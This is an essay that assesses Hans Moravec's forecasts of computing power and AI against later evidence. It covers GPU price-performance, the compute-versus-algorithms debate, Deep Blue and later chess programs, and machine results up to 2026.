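The speed of a GPU depends on how precisely it stores each number. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one and needs less circuitry, so a chip can process more of them each second. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia added direct support for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and, a year later, tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers. Each of the first tensor cores did 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle. Part of the growth in FLOP/s since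 then comes from such specialization, which speeds up a program only if it mostly multiplies blocks of numbers.

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the GPUs that AI researchers commonly used. Del Sozzo and colleagues found similar rates for Nvidia's data-center chips alone. The 32-bit speed of the best chips doubled every 1.67 years and their 16-bit speed every 1.43 years, but the price of a chip doubled every five years. Speed per dollar therefore doubled about every 2.5 years at 32 bits and every two years at 16. All these rates are much slower than Moravec's doubling every year, but much faster than the recent rate for ordinary processors.

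Spending on AI has recently made computing performance per dollar grow faster again. Epoch AI found that the performance of the average AI chip per dollar doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025. Most of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, so its figure of 1.4 trillion per dollar for the end of 2025 equals about 88 billion 16-bit FLOP/s. At that rate, $1,000 bought about 88 trillion operations a second, just short of Moravec's 100 teraops.

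However, a buyer with $1,000 cannot buy a fraction of such a chip. Nvidia's H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, and it also needs a server. Gaming graphics cards are a better test of what fits in a home computer.

### When the hardware crossed each threshold

Computing reached the first threshold in *Mind Children*, 10 teraops for $10 million, in or shortly before 2004, the year Moravec wrote a note about Virginia Tech's $6 million cluster of Macintoshes. In 2002, by Nordhaus's figures, IBM listed a supercomputer at about $30,000 per billion FLOP/s, so 10 trillion FLOP/s would have cost around $300 million. He estimated that the machine cost roughly 34 times as much as a 2004 Dell personal computer for the same speed, so enough Dells to supply 10 trillion FLOP/s would have cost about $9 million, also below Moravec's $10 million.

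Nvidia reached ten teraops for $1,000 in 2017, 13 years before Moravec's date, when it released the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti at $699. The card was rated at about 11 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s. But the supercomputer benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, which gaming cards process far more slowly, so the card could not have matched the cluster on that benchmark.

The date when chips met Moravec's final requirement, 100 teraops for $1,000, depends on the numerical precision and the type of chip. At 16 bits, the GeForce RTX 3080 met it in 2020, rated at 119 trillion FLOP/s and priced at $699. At 32 bits, the first gaming card to reach 100 trillion FLOP/s at about that price, adjusted for inflation, was the RTX 5090 of January 2025, with about 105 trillion FLOP/s for $1,999. Consumer prices had roughly doubled since 1998, so the card cost about $1,000 in the dollars of Moravec's forecast, though that did not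 include the rest of the computer. With the same inflation adjustment, the average AI data-center chip met the requirement at 16 bits around the beginning of 2025.

| Moravec's threshold | His date | Graphics processors | Ordinary processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 teraops for $1,000 | By 2030 | 2017 (32-bit) | Late 2040s at the recent pace |
| 100 teraops for $1,000 | Before 2030 | 2020 (16-bit); 2025 (32-bit, in 1998 dollars) | Late 2060s at the recent pace |

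Graphics processors met Moravec's hardware forecasts early, but ordinary processors, the kind he plotted, will almost certainly miss them by decades.

There is a good case for counting graphics processors (GPUs). Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power starts from edge detection, which applies the same simple arithmetic to every point of a picture. GPUs do this kind of work best, and edge detection doesn't need 32-bit precision. Moravec also counted special-purpose hardware himself when he rated Deep Blue's chess chips, in his 1998 paper, by the speed of the general-purpose computer that could do the same job.

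However, the ratings are peak speeds that few programs reach. A robot's software also includes planning and other step-by-step work that GPUs do badly, just as the processor array in Moravec's laboratory sped up only part of FIDO. The prices leave out electricity and cooling, as do those in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart built on Epoch AI's data.

The forecast also came true for a different reason from the one Moravec gave in 1998. The doubling time got longer instead of shorter, and electron-wave switches did not replace ordinary transistors. Prices kept falling because a cheap product had millions of buyers. This is much closer to his 1976 argument, in which he expected processors in household goods to bring down the price of computing as the portable radio had brought down the price of transistors.

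### One megabyte per MIPS

A brain-equivalent computer also needs memory. Moravec's rule of one megabyte for each MIPS calls for 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes.

Memory has become cheaper at a steady pace. The 1976 chart gives a price of a tenth of a cent per bit, or about $8,400 a megabyte. In January 2017, the blogger Woodbury (2017) put 4 gigabytes at $20, or half a cent a megabyte. The price fell by a factor of 1.7 million in 42 years, halving every two years.

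The price of memory has not fallen far enough for a $1,000 brain. At the 2017 price, 100 terabytes would cost about $500,000, and even at $1 a gigabyte they would cost $100,000. For them to cost $1,000, the price would have to fall to a cent a gigabyte. That would take nine more halvings from the 2017 level, which at the old pace means about 2035. At Woodbury's price for hard disks, about ten cents a gigabyte, 100 terabytes would cost $10,000. But disks are far too slow, because Moravec's rule in effect requires a computer to run through its whole memory in about a second.

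The chips that reached the speed Moravec called for have very little memory. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about one three-thousandth of what his rule requires for its 32-bit speed. The gap is growing, since Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory of Nvidia's data-center chips takes about 3.3 years to double, twice as long as their 32-bit speed does. Moravec named video processors as one exception to his rule, but he treated them as specialized machines and thought that a robot dealing with people would need about the usual ratio of memory to speed. If he was right, the $1,000 computer of 2025 had the speed he called for but thousands of times too little memory.

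## The history of AI hardware as evidence that computing sets the pace

The falling price of computing helps predict when thinking machines will arrive only if a lack of computing power is what holds AI back. Moravec's main evidence for this was the history of his own field. In his account, AI made little progress for thirty years because its computers got no faster, then progressed rapidly as soon as they sped up.

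### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec wrote in the 1998 paper that general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Spending per machine fell about as fast as computing got cheaper, so AI researchers got the same speed for less money.

| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a 1998 supercomputer (tens of millions of dollars) | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
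| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1994 | Not named | Not given | 30 MIPS |
| 1998 | Not named | Not given | 500 MIPS |

In the 1950s the few AI centers had the largest computers of the day, because governments hoped for benefits such as automatic translation from Russian. The first programs disappointed them. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States kept paying for medium-sized machines in case AI suddenly succeeded somewhere else. Military funding ran out as the Vietnam War ended, and the laboratories spent most of the 1970s on aging PDP-10s. Funding recovered a little in the 1980s, but many more groups had to share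 it. The nuclear weapons laboratories started the 1960s with similar computers, according to *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, but repeatedly replaced theirs with new supercomputers.

By 1990 researchers had no reason to buy cheaper computers, so they began to use improvements in hardware to gain speed. Within a few years, programs could read print, recognize speech and translate, and robots drove across the country and along office corridors. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. The search took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS.

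Moravec also had an explanation for why so many researchers thought 1 MIPS was plenty. The first computers did as much arithmetic as thousands of clerks, which made them look far more powerful than a brain. But people are very bad at arithmetic, and use tens of billions of neurons to work through about one digit a second. A brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would outperform those early computers a millionfold.

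### How flat the line was

The stagnation was less complete than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the 1998 paper, Moravec wrote that widely available computers reached 10 MIPS at the end of the 1980s, and he dated the first good text-reading programs to the same time. The 1-MIPS machine of 1990 was the cheapest computer on sale, and many researchers must have had faster ones. The increase in power probably began a few years before 1990.

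The table also gives computing power per machine, not per user. A PDP-10 served many users at once, and in his 1976 essay Moravec estimated that sharing cut each user's portion to about a tenth. A researcher who moved from a shared PDP-10 to a private Sun-3 therefore got about ten times as much computing power, although both computers ran at about 1 MIPS.

Leading projects also used more computing over time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers 121 milestone systems built between 1952 and 2022. Until about 2010, the amount of computing used to train them doubled every 17 to 29 months. Even the slower rate gives a five-thousandfold increase over thirty years. Some of that increase may come from longer training runs, since the study counts total operations. The study also covers only programs that learn. Still, the 1-MIPS line describes ordinary AI projects much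 better than the most ambitious ones.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. By Moravec's own account, AI lost its funding partly because its results were poor. Slow progress led to weak computers as well as the other way round, so we cannot tell how much the computers slowed progress just because the two went together for thirty years.

### McCarthy's slow-run test

McCarthy had challenged the whole argument less than three weeks after Moravec wrote it down. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that computers of the time, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He also thought the ideas of the time might achieve neither, even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. These opinions are consistent if what was missing was the right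 program. He conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

McCarthy then calculated from Moravec's numbers that a PDP-10, taking 160 seconds for each of about 1,000 simple operations, should need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process a million-pixel picture fully. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy expected the newer KL-10 to need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. He argued that if speed was the only obstacle to computer vision, it should already be possible to demonstrate a solution.

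This is a fair test, because a slow computer running a program gives the same answer as a fast one, only later. Speed matters for a robot that has to get out of the way of something, but not for analyzing a photograph. Without a time limit, the only question is whether anyone has a program that works, and in 1976 nobody did. Moravec had asserted in his essay that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems", which McCarthy called simply false. McCarthy was right, at least about vision. Moravec had guessed how many operations the brain applies to a picture, but he did not know what those operations were.

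Moravec's estimates depended on favorable practical conditions. His figure of 160 seconds assumed there was room to store a picture of a million pixels, which at eight bits a pixel would fill most of a PDP-10's memory. It also assumed tightly written machine code and a computer with no other users. By the figures in his essay, someone sharing the machine and working in an interpreted language would have about a thousandth of its power, so the 44 hours would become five years.

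His better answer was that more computing power would help people find a program. Researchers could try out competing schemes that were then impractical, he wrote, and the results would often suggest improvements. A researcher with sole use of a PDP-10 could do fewer than 200 runs of 44 hours in a year. On a computer a thousand times as fast, each run would take less than three minutes. McCarthy's test shows that the program was missing, but it doesn't rule out that faster computers would have helped someone write it.

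### Running a vision program and producing one

The later history of image recognition supports both men on different points. EfficientNet-B2, the image-classification network that Carlsmith used for his brain estimates, needs about a billion operations per image. A 1-MIPS computer could do that in roughly 17 minutes if its memory could hold the network. So a 1976 computer was fast enough to recognize the contents of a photograph, and McCarthy's limit of 160,000 seconds allowed far more time than it needed.

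The turning point for neural networks came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won a contest for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network, AlexNet, won by a wide margin. Its basic design, with layers of small filters adjusted using examples, dated from the 1980s. The researchers added some improvements in method, 1.2 million labeled photographs, and two gaming graphics cards that trained the network in five to six days.

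Each card could do about 1.5 trillion operations a second. Even if they averaged only a tenth of that, a 1-MIPS computer would have needed nearly 5,000 years for the same training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that better methods cut the computing needed to match AlexNet 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Even with that reduction, a 1-MIPS computer would need about a century.

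A laboratory in 1976 could therefore have run a good vision program but could not have trained one. McCarthy might have replied that a sufficiently clever person could write the program by hand. Nobody has proved this impossible, but the vision programs people wrote by hand over several decades were not nearly good enough.

### The typical computer or the best one

In the 1998 exchange, Hanson asked which computers Moravec thought mattered. If progress depended on what the typical researcher had, funders could speed AI up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. If it depended on the best computer that anyone in AI could use, Moravec needed to show which computer that was at each point between 1960 and 1990. Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, which had thousands of small processors, before 1990.

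Moravec replied that AI never had the money for a supercomputer. All the millions spent on the field over decades would not have bought a serious one, let alone kept it running. Cheaper special-purpose machines usually took about five years to get working, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less. In 1992 he had tried a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. His mapping program had to line up two grids repeatedly, and the processors exchanged data too slowly for that. He programmed it in half a dozen ways and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 MIPS from the workstation on his desk.

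Like FIDO's processor array, the machine helped one robot program much less than one would expect from its size. That does not fully answer Hanson, because the program suited the machine badly, so we can learn little from it about the best results anyone in AI achieved with the machine.

Moravec's first response to the idea of firing researchers was that giving all the equipment to 1 percent of the laboratories would increase their computing power a hundredfold, putting them about seven years ahead, but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic this would still be a gain. Moravec then worked out a simple model in which a researcher and a 100-MIPS computer each cost $100,000 a year, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS.

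| Researchers | Power each, compared with the baseline | Year the hardware is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

The model understates the gain because it leaves about half of the saved money unspent. If ten researchers shared the entire budget, each would have nearly 200 times the baseline computing power, and the date would be about another year earlier.

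Moravec did not recommend this, because he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in 14 years. Many discoveries depend on luck, he argued, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This concession makes the number of researchers a second limit on progress, so his claim becomes that computing was the scarcer of the two at the time. He accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if someone suddenly gave a few researchers 100 teraops.

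Hanson replied that the model lacked a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given mix of computers and researchers produces. He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people as soon as the hardware became cheap enough.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate such a function using data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how far each company shifted from staff to computing as computing got cheaper relative to salaries. A large shift suggests that one can replace the other. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if the two replace each other easily and zero if research needs them in fixed proportions.

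Their first estimate was 2.58, which means researchers can easily replace computing. They then measured computing by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate dropped to about zero. Models had grown so much that each of these experiments became more expensive even though computing got cheaper. If the first estimate also held for earlier decades, more researchers could have made up for the weak computers of 1960 to 1990, whereas if the second held, no number of researchers would have been enough. The data are too thin to show which is right, because there are only 27 observations and the analysis assumes that research always used a third as much computing as training did.

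### Fields that seemed to need knowledge

Hanson's other objection was that Moravec had picked his evidence from the wrong fields. Progress had followed computer speed in chess (which had access to much larger machines), image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need so much computing. These researchers worked on problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knows. They blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge they had to enter, so faster computers might not help them.

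Moravec answered that McCarthy and others had made a giant mistake by copying only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster computers would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but he agreed that bigger systems would need much more data gathering than anyone had yet done, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

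Duch raised a related doubt, citing Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government program of the 1980s to build computers for AI. The project advertised how many logical inferences its machines could make each second, but it achieved little. Duch thought speed and the right structure were both necessary. Moravec replied that a mouse could not reach human intelligence with a brain a thousandth the size of ours, and that AI's computers had been a hundred million times too weak. That supports the need for scale, which Duch had not denied, but it doesn't show that scale is enough. The Japanese machines are a clear case of faster hardware for AI that brought little progress, although they were built for formal logic, the approach Moravec trusted least.

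Twenty-one years later, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, made a broader version of Moravec's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He reviewed the history of work on chess, Go, speech and vision. In each field, researchers built human knowledge into their programs, which helped only for a while. General methods that could use more computing, mainly search and learning, eventually outperformed these programs. In a speech recognition competition of the 1970s, for example, statistical programs beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

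Sutton complained that most researchers had worked as if the computing available to them were constant. If Moravec's table is roughly right, it nearly was constant for an ordinary AI project between 1960 and 1990. Building in knowledge was a sensible approach while computing power barely grew, but researchers kept doing it after that changed.

Sutton's examples come from much the same fields as Moravec's, so Hanson's objection applies to them too. Language is a better test, because it seemed to depend on knowledge more than almost anything else. Language models now acquire most of that knowledge by processing huge amounts of text, so computing can extract what researchers once expected to enter by hand. This largely answers Hanson's objection and also counts against Moravec's plan to build AI from separately programmed modules, although the method depends on text that people had to write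 first.

### Dividing progress between computing and algorithms

Language models are also much better documented than the AI programs of the 1970s, so several recent studies have tried to measure how much each cause contributes. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They related each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning to the computing used in training, the release date and the company that made it. Computing explained 77 percent of the best model's performance in the first part of the period and 88 percent in the last.

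The computing used to train the best models grew nearly 5,000-fold over that time. Improvements in method shared across the industry had the effect of only a 7.5-fold increase in computing. Methods mattered much more for small models. Among the major companies, the computing needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold.

These results favor Moravec's view, but they cover less than three years, and nearly all the models already used the transformer, a network design from 2017. Comparing these models therefore can't show how much the transformer itself improved performance.

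Gundlach and colleagues looked at a longer period and ran experiments to find out where gains in efficiency came from. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the computing used to train them grew about ten-millionfold. Gundlach's team removed recent improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed to do equally well. All the improvements they tested together raised efficiency less than tenfold, and others in the literature contributed a further factor of less than ten.

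The rest seems to come from algorithms that help more as models get larger. The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks previously used for text, and found that the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. When they extended the trend to the scale of 2023, 88 percent of the efficiency gain they could account for (measured on a logarithmic scale) came from the transformer and from a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it learns from.

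Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that this extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. But if the pattern holds, there is no fixed way to divide the credit between computing and algorithms. Much of the transformer's benefit appears only with a lot of computing, and the same computing would achieve far less without the transformer.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of the yearly gain from better software. They agree closely, with the computing needed for a given result halving every six to eight months, but Epoch AI's wider survey found error ranges from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

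Data complicates the division further. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues from experience that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Epoch AI finds this plausible and gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one. It kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training computing. The 3 percent excludes the computing used to train the larger model, so some of what looks like better data is also computing done earlier.

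### A transformer on a 1970s minicomputer

A hobby project ran a modern method on the kind of hardware Moravec complained about. In March 2026 the programmer dbrll described in *ATTN/11* how to train a transformer on a real PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer, with 32 kilobytes of memory. The network has 1,216 adjustable numbers and took five and a half minutes to learn to reverse a row of eight digits. The first version, in Fortran, would have taken about six and a half hours. Separate learning rates for different parts of the network, simpler arithmetic and hand-written machine code made training about 70 times as fast.

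So the transformer could have run in the 1970s, but it would have been very hard to see what it was good for. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) points out that reversing digits is trivial for an ordinary program. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM when training used 10¹⁵ operations, which would take a 1-MIPS computer 32 years. A researcher who thought of the transformer in 1976 could not have run the comparison that shows its value. In the hobby project, dbrll also had the advantage of knowing that the design worked and testing it on a modern computer first.

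This history is the best support for the reply to McCarthy based on Moravec's case. Researchers use computing power to run programs, but it also determines which ideas they can test, and some good ideas look unremarkable on a small computer.

### Computing, money, data and ideas rose together

After 1990, AI gained faster computers, but also commercial funding, digital text and pictures, better learning methods and many more researchers. Because these changes happened together, the timing of AI's successes can't show how much each contributed. Cases where only one of them changed are more informative.

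Moravec's 1996 room-mapping program is a clear case of computing holding back a result, since it reached a useful speed once ordinary computers got faster. EQP is nearly as clear a case, because a program that searches for proofs needs no collection of examples. FIDO, by contrast, ran far faster than the Cart's program mostly because of better methods and cameras. These cases show that either computing or ideas can hold back a particular task, but not that results follow new hardware after a predictable delay.

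AlexNet shows how long the delay can be. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 trillion operations a second, about half the combined speed of the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet. If it had worked as efficiently as they did, it could have done the same training in less than two weeks. But supercomputers of that class cost tens of millions of dollars, while the two cards together cost about $1,000. The 15-year wait fits Moravec's view that AI needs cheap computers because nobody would devote a supercomputer to it. But a lack of data could explain the wait equally well, since the collection of labeled photographs that AlexNet learned from did not exist until 2009.

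## Chess and the order in which machines overtake people

Chess programmers avoided the shortage of computing power that Moravec blamed for AI's slow progress. Computer companies lent them their best machines because famous matches gave the companies free advertising. A chess computer reached world champion level in 1997, when most AI programs still ran at a few hundred MIPS. Moravec used this result to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He also placed chess on a map of human skills that shows the order in which he expected machines to overtake people.

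### The Deep Blue calculation

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match. It chose its moves by searching through huge numbers of possible continuations, mostly on special chips that could only play chess. To place it on his scale, Moravec worked out how fast an ordinary computer would have to be to search at the same rate. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions for each position:

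200 million positions × 16,000 instructions = 3.2 trillion instructions a second, or about 3 million MIPS

Deep Blue had about one thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS that Moravec had estimated for the brain. Brains did not evolve to play chess, so even a great player can use only part of the brain's power on it. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov used one thirtieth of his, and concluded that the match between them supported his estimate.

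Deep Blue's speed is known fairly well. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed its chips, wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999) that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to process each position. That would make Deep Blue equivalent to up to 8 million MIPS, or a twelfth of the brain estimate. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. At Moravec's figure of 16,000 instructions per position, that comes to 2 million MIPS, or a fiftieth of the brain estimate.

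The fraction is the weak point, because Moravec had no separate measurement of how efficiently a brain plays chess. He got one thirtieth by dividing Deep Blue's speed by his estimate for the brain, and then judged the answer plausible. The fraction would have been about a third with his 1991 estimate of 10 million MIPS, and about one three-thousandth with the 10 billion MIPS that Sandberg suggested. Either could also seem plausible, since by Moravec's own figures people do general arithmetic with less than a hundred-trillionth of the brain's power.

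Chess could still have set a minimum for the estimate of the brain's computing power. If no machine slower than 3 million MIPS could match Kasparov, his brain had to be equivalent to at least that much. But this inference fails if a better program could match him on a slower machine.

Even in 1997 there were signs that speed only partly explained Deep Blue's success. An earlier version had lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in 1996 while searching 50 to 100 million positions a second, and the 1997 version was at most about two and a half times as fast on average. Campbell and colleagues had spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function, which judges how good a position is.

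Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, drew a bolder conclusion from Deep Blue in the 1998 peer commentary. He guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of its chess chips. Moravec had counted 256 of them (there were really 480), so by that estimate an engineer could match Deep Blue by adding less than $6,000 of hardware to a good desktop computer. Because such chips can be reprogrammed for other tasks, Clemmensen thought the hardware for human-level AI was already available. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helps but thought its advantage might not last. Deep Blue's rating of 3 million MIPS measures only the computing power an ordinary computer would need to imitate the chips at chess, so similar chips might not be worth as many MIPS at other tasks.

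### Beating champions with less computing

Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as world champion, lost 4–2 to the program Deep Fritz in Bonn in late 2006 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). Deep Fritz came on a DVD and, according to the German weekly Jungle World, ran on a computer with two Intel Core 2 Duo processors. A photograph of the screen shows it searching about 9.5 million positions a second, a twentieth of Deep Blue's speed (Friedel, *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, 2022).

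At Moravec's 16,000 instructions per position, the machine's search speed would require about 150,000 MIPS. The real figure was probably lower, because its two processors could hardly run that fast. Kramnik helped the machine by overlooking a checkmate in one move in a game that was heading for a draw. If he had drawn it, the final score would have been 3.5 to 2.5, the same as in Deep Blue's match.

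Three years later, a program running on a phone beat grandmasters. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) reports that the program scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament, a performance rating of 2938. Kasparov's rating had just passed 2800 before he played Deep Blue. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* gives the phone's processor speed as 528 MHz, or roughly 500 MIPS if it executed one instruction per clock cycle. The tournament is weaker evidence than a match against a champion, since one of the grandmasters the program beat was rated only 2522.

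*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes an experiment that tested how well Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, would play on slower computers. The experimenter limited the number of positions it could search and had it play 10,000 simulated matches against slowed-down copies of itself and older programs. It fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 1994 desktop computer. The test did not reproduce the small memories of old computers, and all the opponents were programs. But even if the true figure is several times higher, it is still thousands of times below Moravec's rating of Deep Blue.

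| Machine or program | Result | Approximate computing | Share of Moravec's brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (Moravec's rating) | Beat Kasparov, 1997 | 3 million MIPS | 1/30 |
| Deep Blue (Hsu's rating) | The same match | 8 million MIPS | 1/12 |
| Deep Fritz | Beat Kramnik, 2006 | At most 150,000 MIPS | 1/660 |
| Pocket Fritz 4 | Won a tournament with grandmasters, 2009 | 500 MIPS | 1/200,000 |
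| Stockfish 8, slowed down | Kasparov's level in simulation, 2020 | 68 MIPS | 1/1,500,000 |

Deep Blue's way of searching explains part of the gap. Its chips kept no table of positions they had already examined, and its designers left out methods of skipping unpromising moves because they had too little evidence that those methods were safe. So 3 million MIPS was the computing power needed to play championship chess in one particular way. The lower bound that chess sets on the brain's computing power has fallen below 100 MIPS, which is far too low to support Moravec's estimate or to count against it.

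### The landscape of human competence

Moravec's account of which skills machines would match after chess has held up better than his calculation. In the 1998 paper, he compared human skills to a landscape and rising computer performance to a flood. Arithmetic and rote memorization are the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the mountain peaks.

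The water had begun to cover the lowlands about fifty years earlier, when computers replaced human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 it had reached the foothills. Moravec wrote that at that rate it would cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048, and that machines could then interact as intelligently as any person on any subject.

He also used the landscape to explain why few people saw any intelligence in computers. Most people live on the peaks, so the few specialists who work on each patch of lower ground notice the water first. Kasparov thought he saw an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue's play, and mathematicians had a similar impression of EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture. Moravec expected more people to have this impression as machines became good at things more people understand.

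### Moravec's paradox

The order in which Moravec expected machines to overtake people comes from an observation now called Moravec's paradox, that much of what is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa. In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult's level, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

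Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* that in the early 1970s, programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year college students. When researchers connected cameras and mechanical arms to the same computers, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but any machine roboticists could have built to move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

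Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors had to see and move to survive, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at it. Nearly everyone has these skills, so we don't notice how remarkable they are. He called people "prodigious olympians in perceptual and motor areas". Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are still bad at it, which is why chess looks difficult to us.

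In his 1991 essay, Moravec estimated that average computers of the time were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. In 1989, for example, a computer calculated pi to more than a billion decimal places. The longest calculation by hand, by William Shanks in 1873, took years and reached 707 places, but was wrong after the 527th.

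These figures can be used to estimate when computers would reach each part of the landscape. In 1991 Moravec put the rate of improvement at a thousandfold every twenty years, so computers would make up the last factor of a million in forty years, by 2031.

### The predicted order and the record to 2026

Machines had already overtaken people, or were starting to, at four of the seven skills on the map when Moravec drew it. Only machines' later progress in mathematics and in the three skills he placed on the peaks can test the map as a forecast.

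| Skill | Place on the map | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, rote memorization | Lowlands | Computers overtook people long before 1998 |
| Chess | Foothills | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Theorem proving | Foothills | EQP settled one open problem in 1996; AI systems solved famous ones in 2026 |
| Social interaction | Peak | AI systems out-persuaded experts in 2026 |
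| Locomotion, hand-eye coordination | Peaks | Robots still lag behind people in everyday physical work |

Mathematics turned out to be much harder for machines than its place in the foothills implied. EQP's proof in 1996 was a success, but nearly thirty years passed before AI began to solve the most famous open problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

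On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day.

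According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone than the Erdős result is.

Moravec's map put social interaction on a peak and mathematics in the foothills, but AI overtook experts at persuasion within months of the great mathematical results. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion is only one social skill, though, and winning a donation is very different from raising a child or calming a crowd.

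Perception does not fit well either. In 1991 Moravec put both perception and movement a million times beyond the average computer. But programs became good at recognizing objects in photographs soon after 2012, years before they could hold a fluent conversation or do original mathematics.

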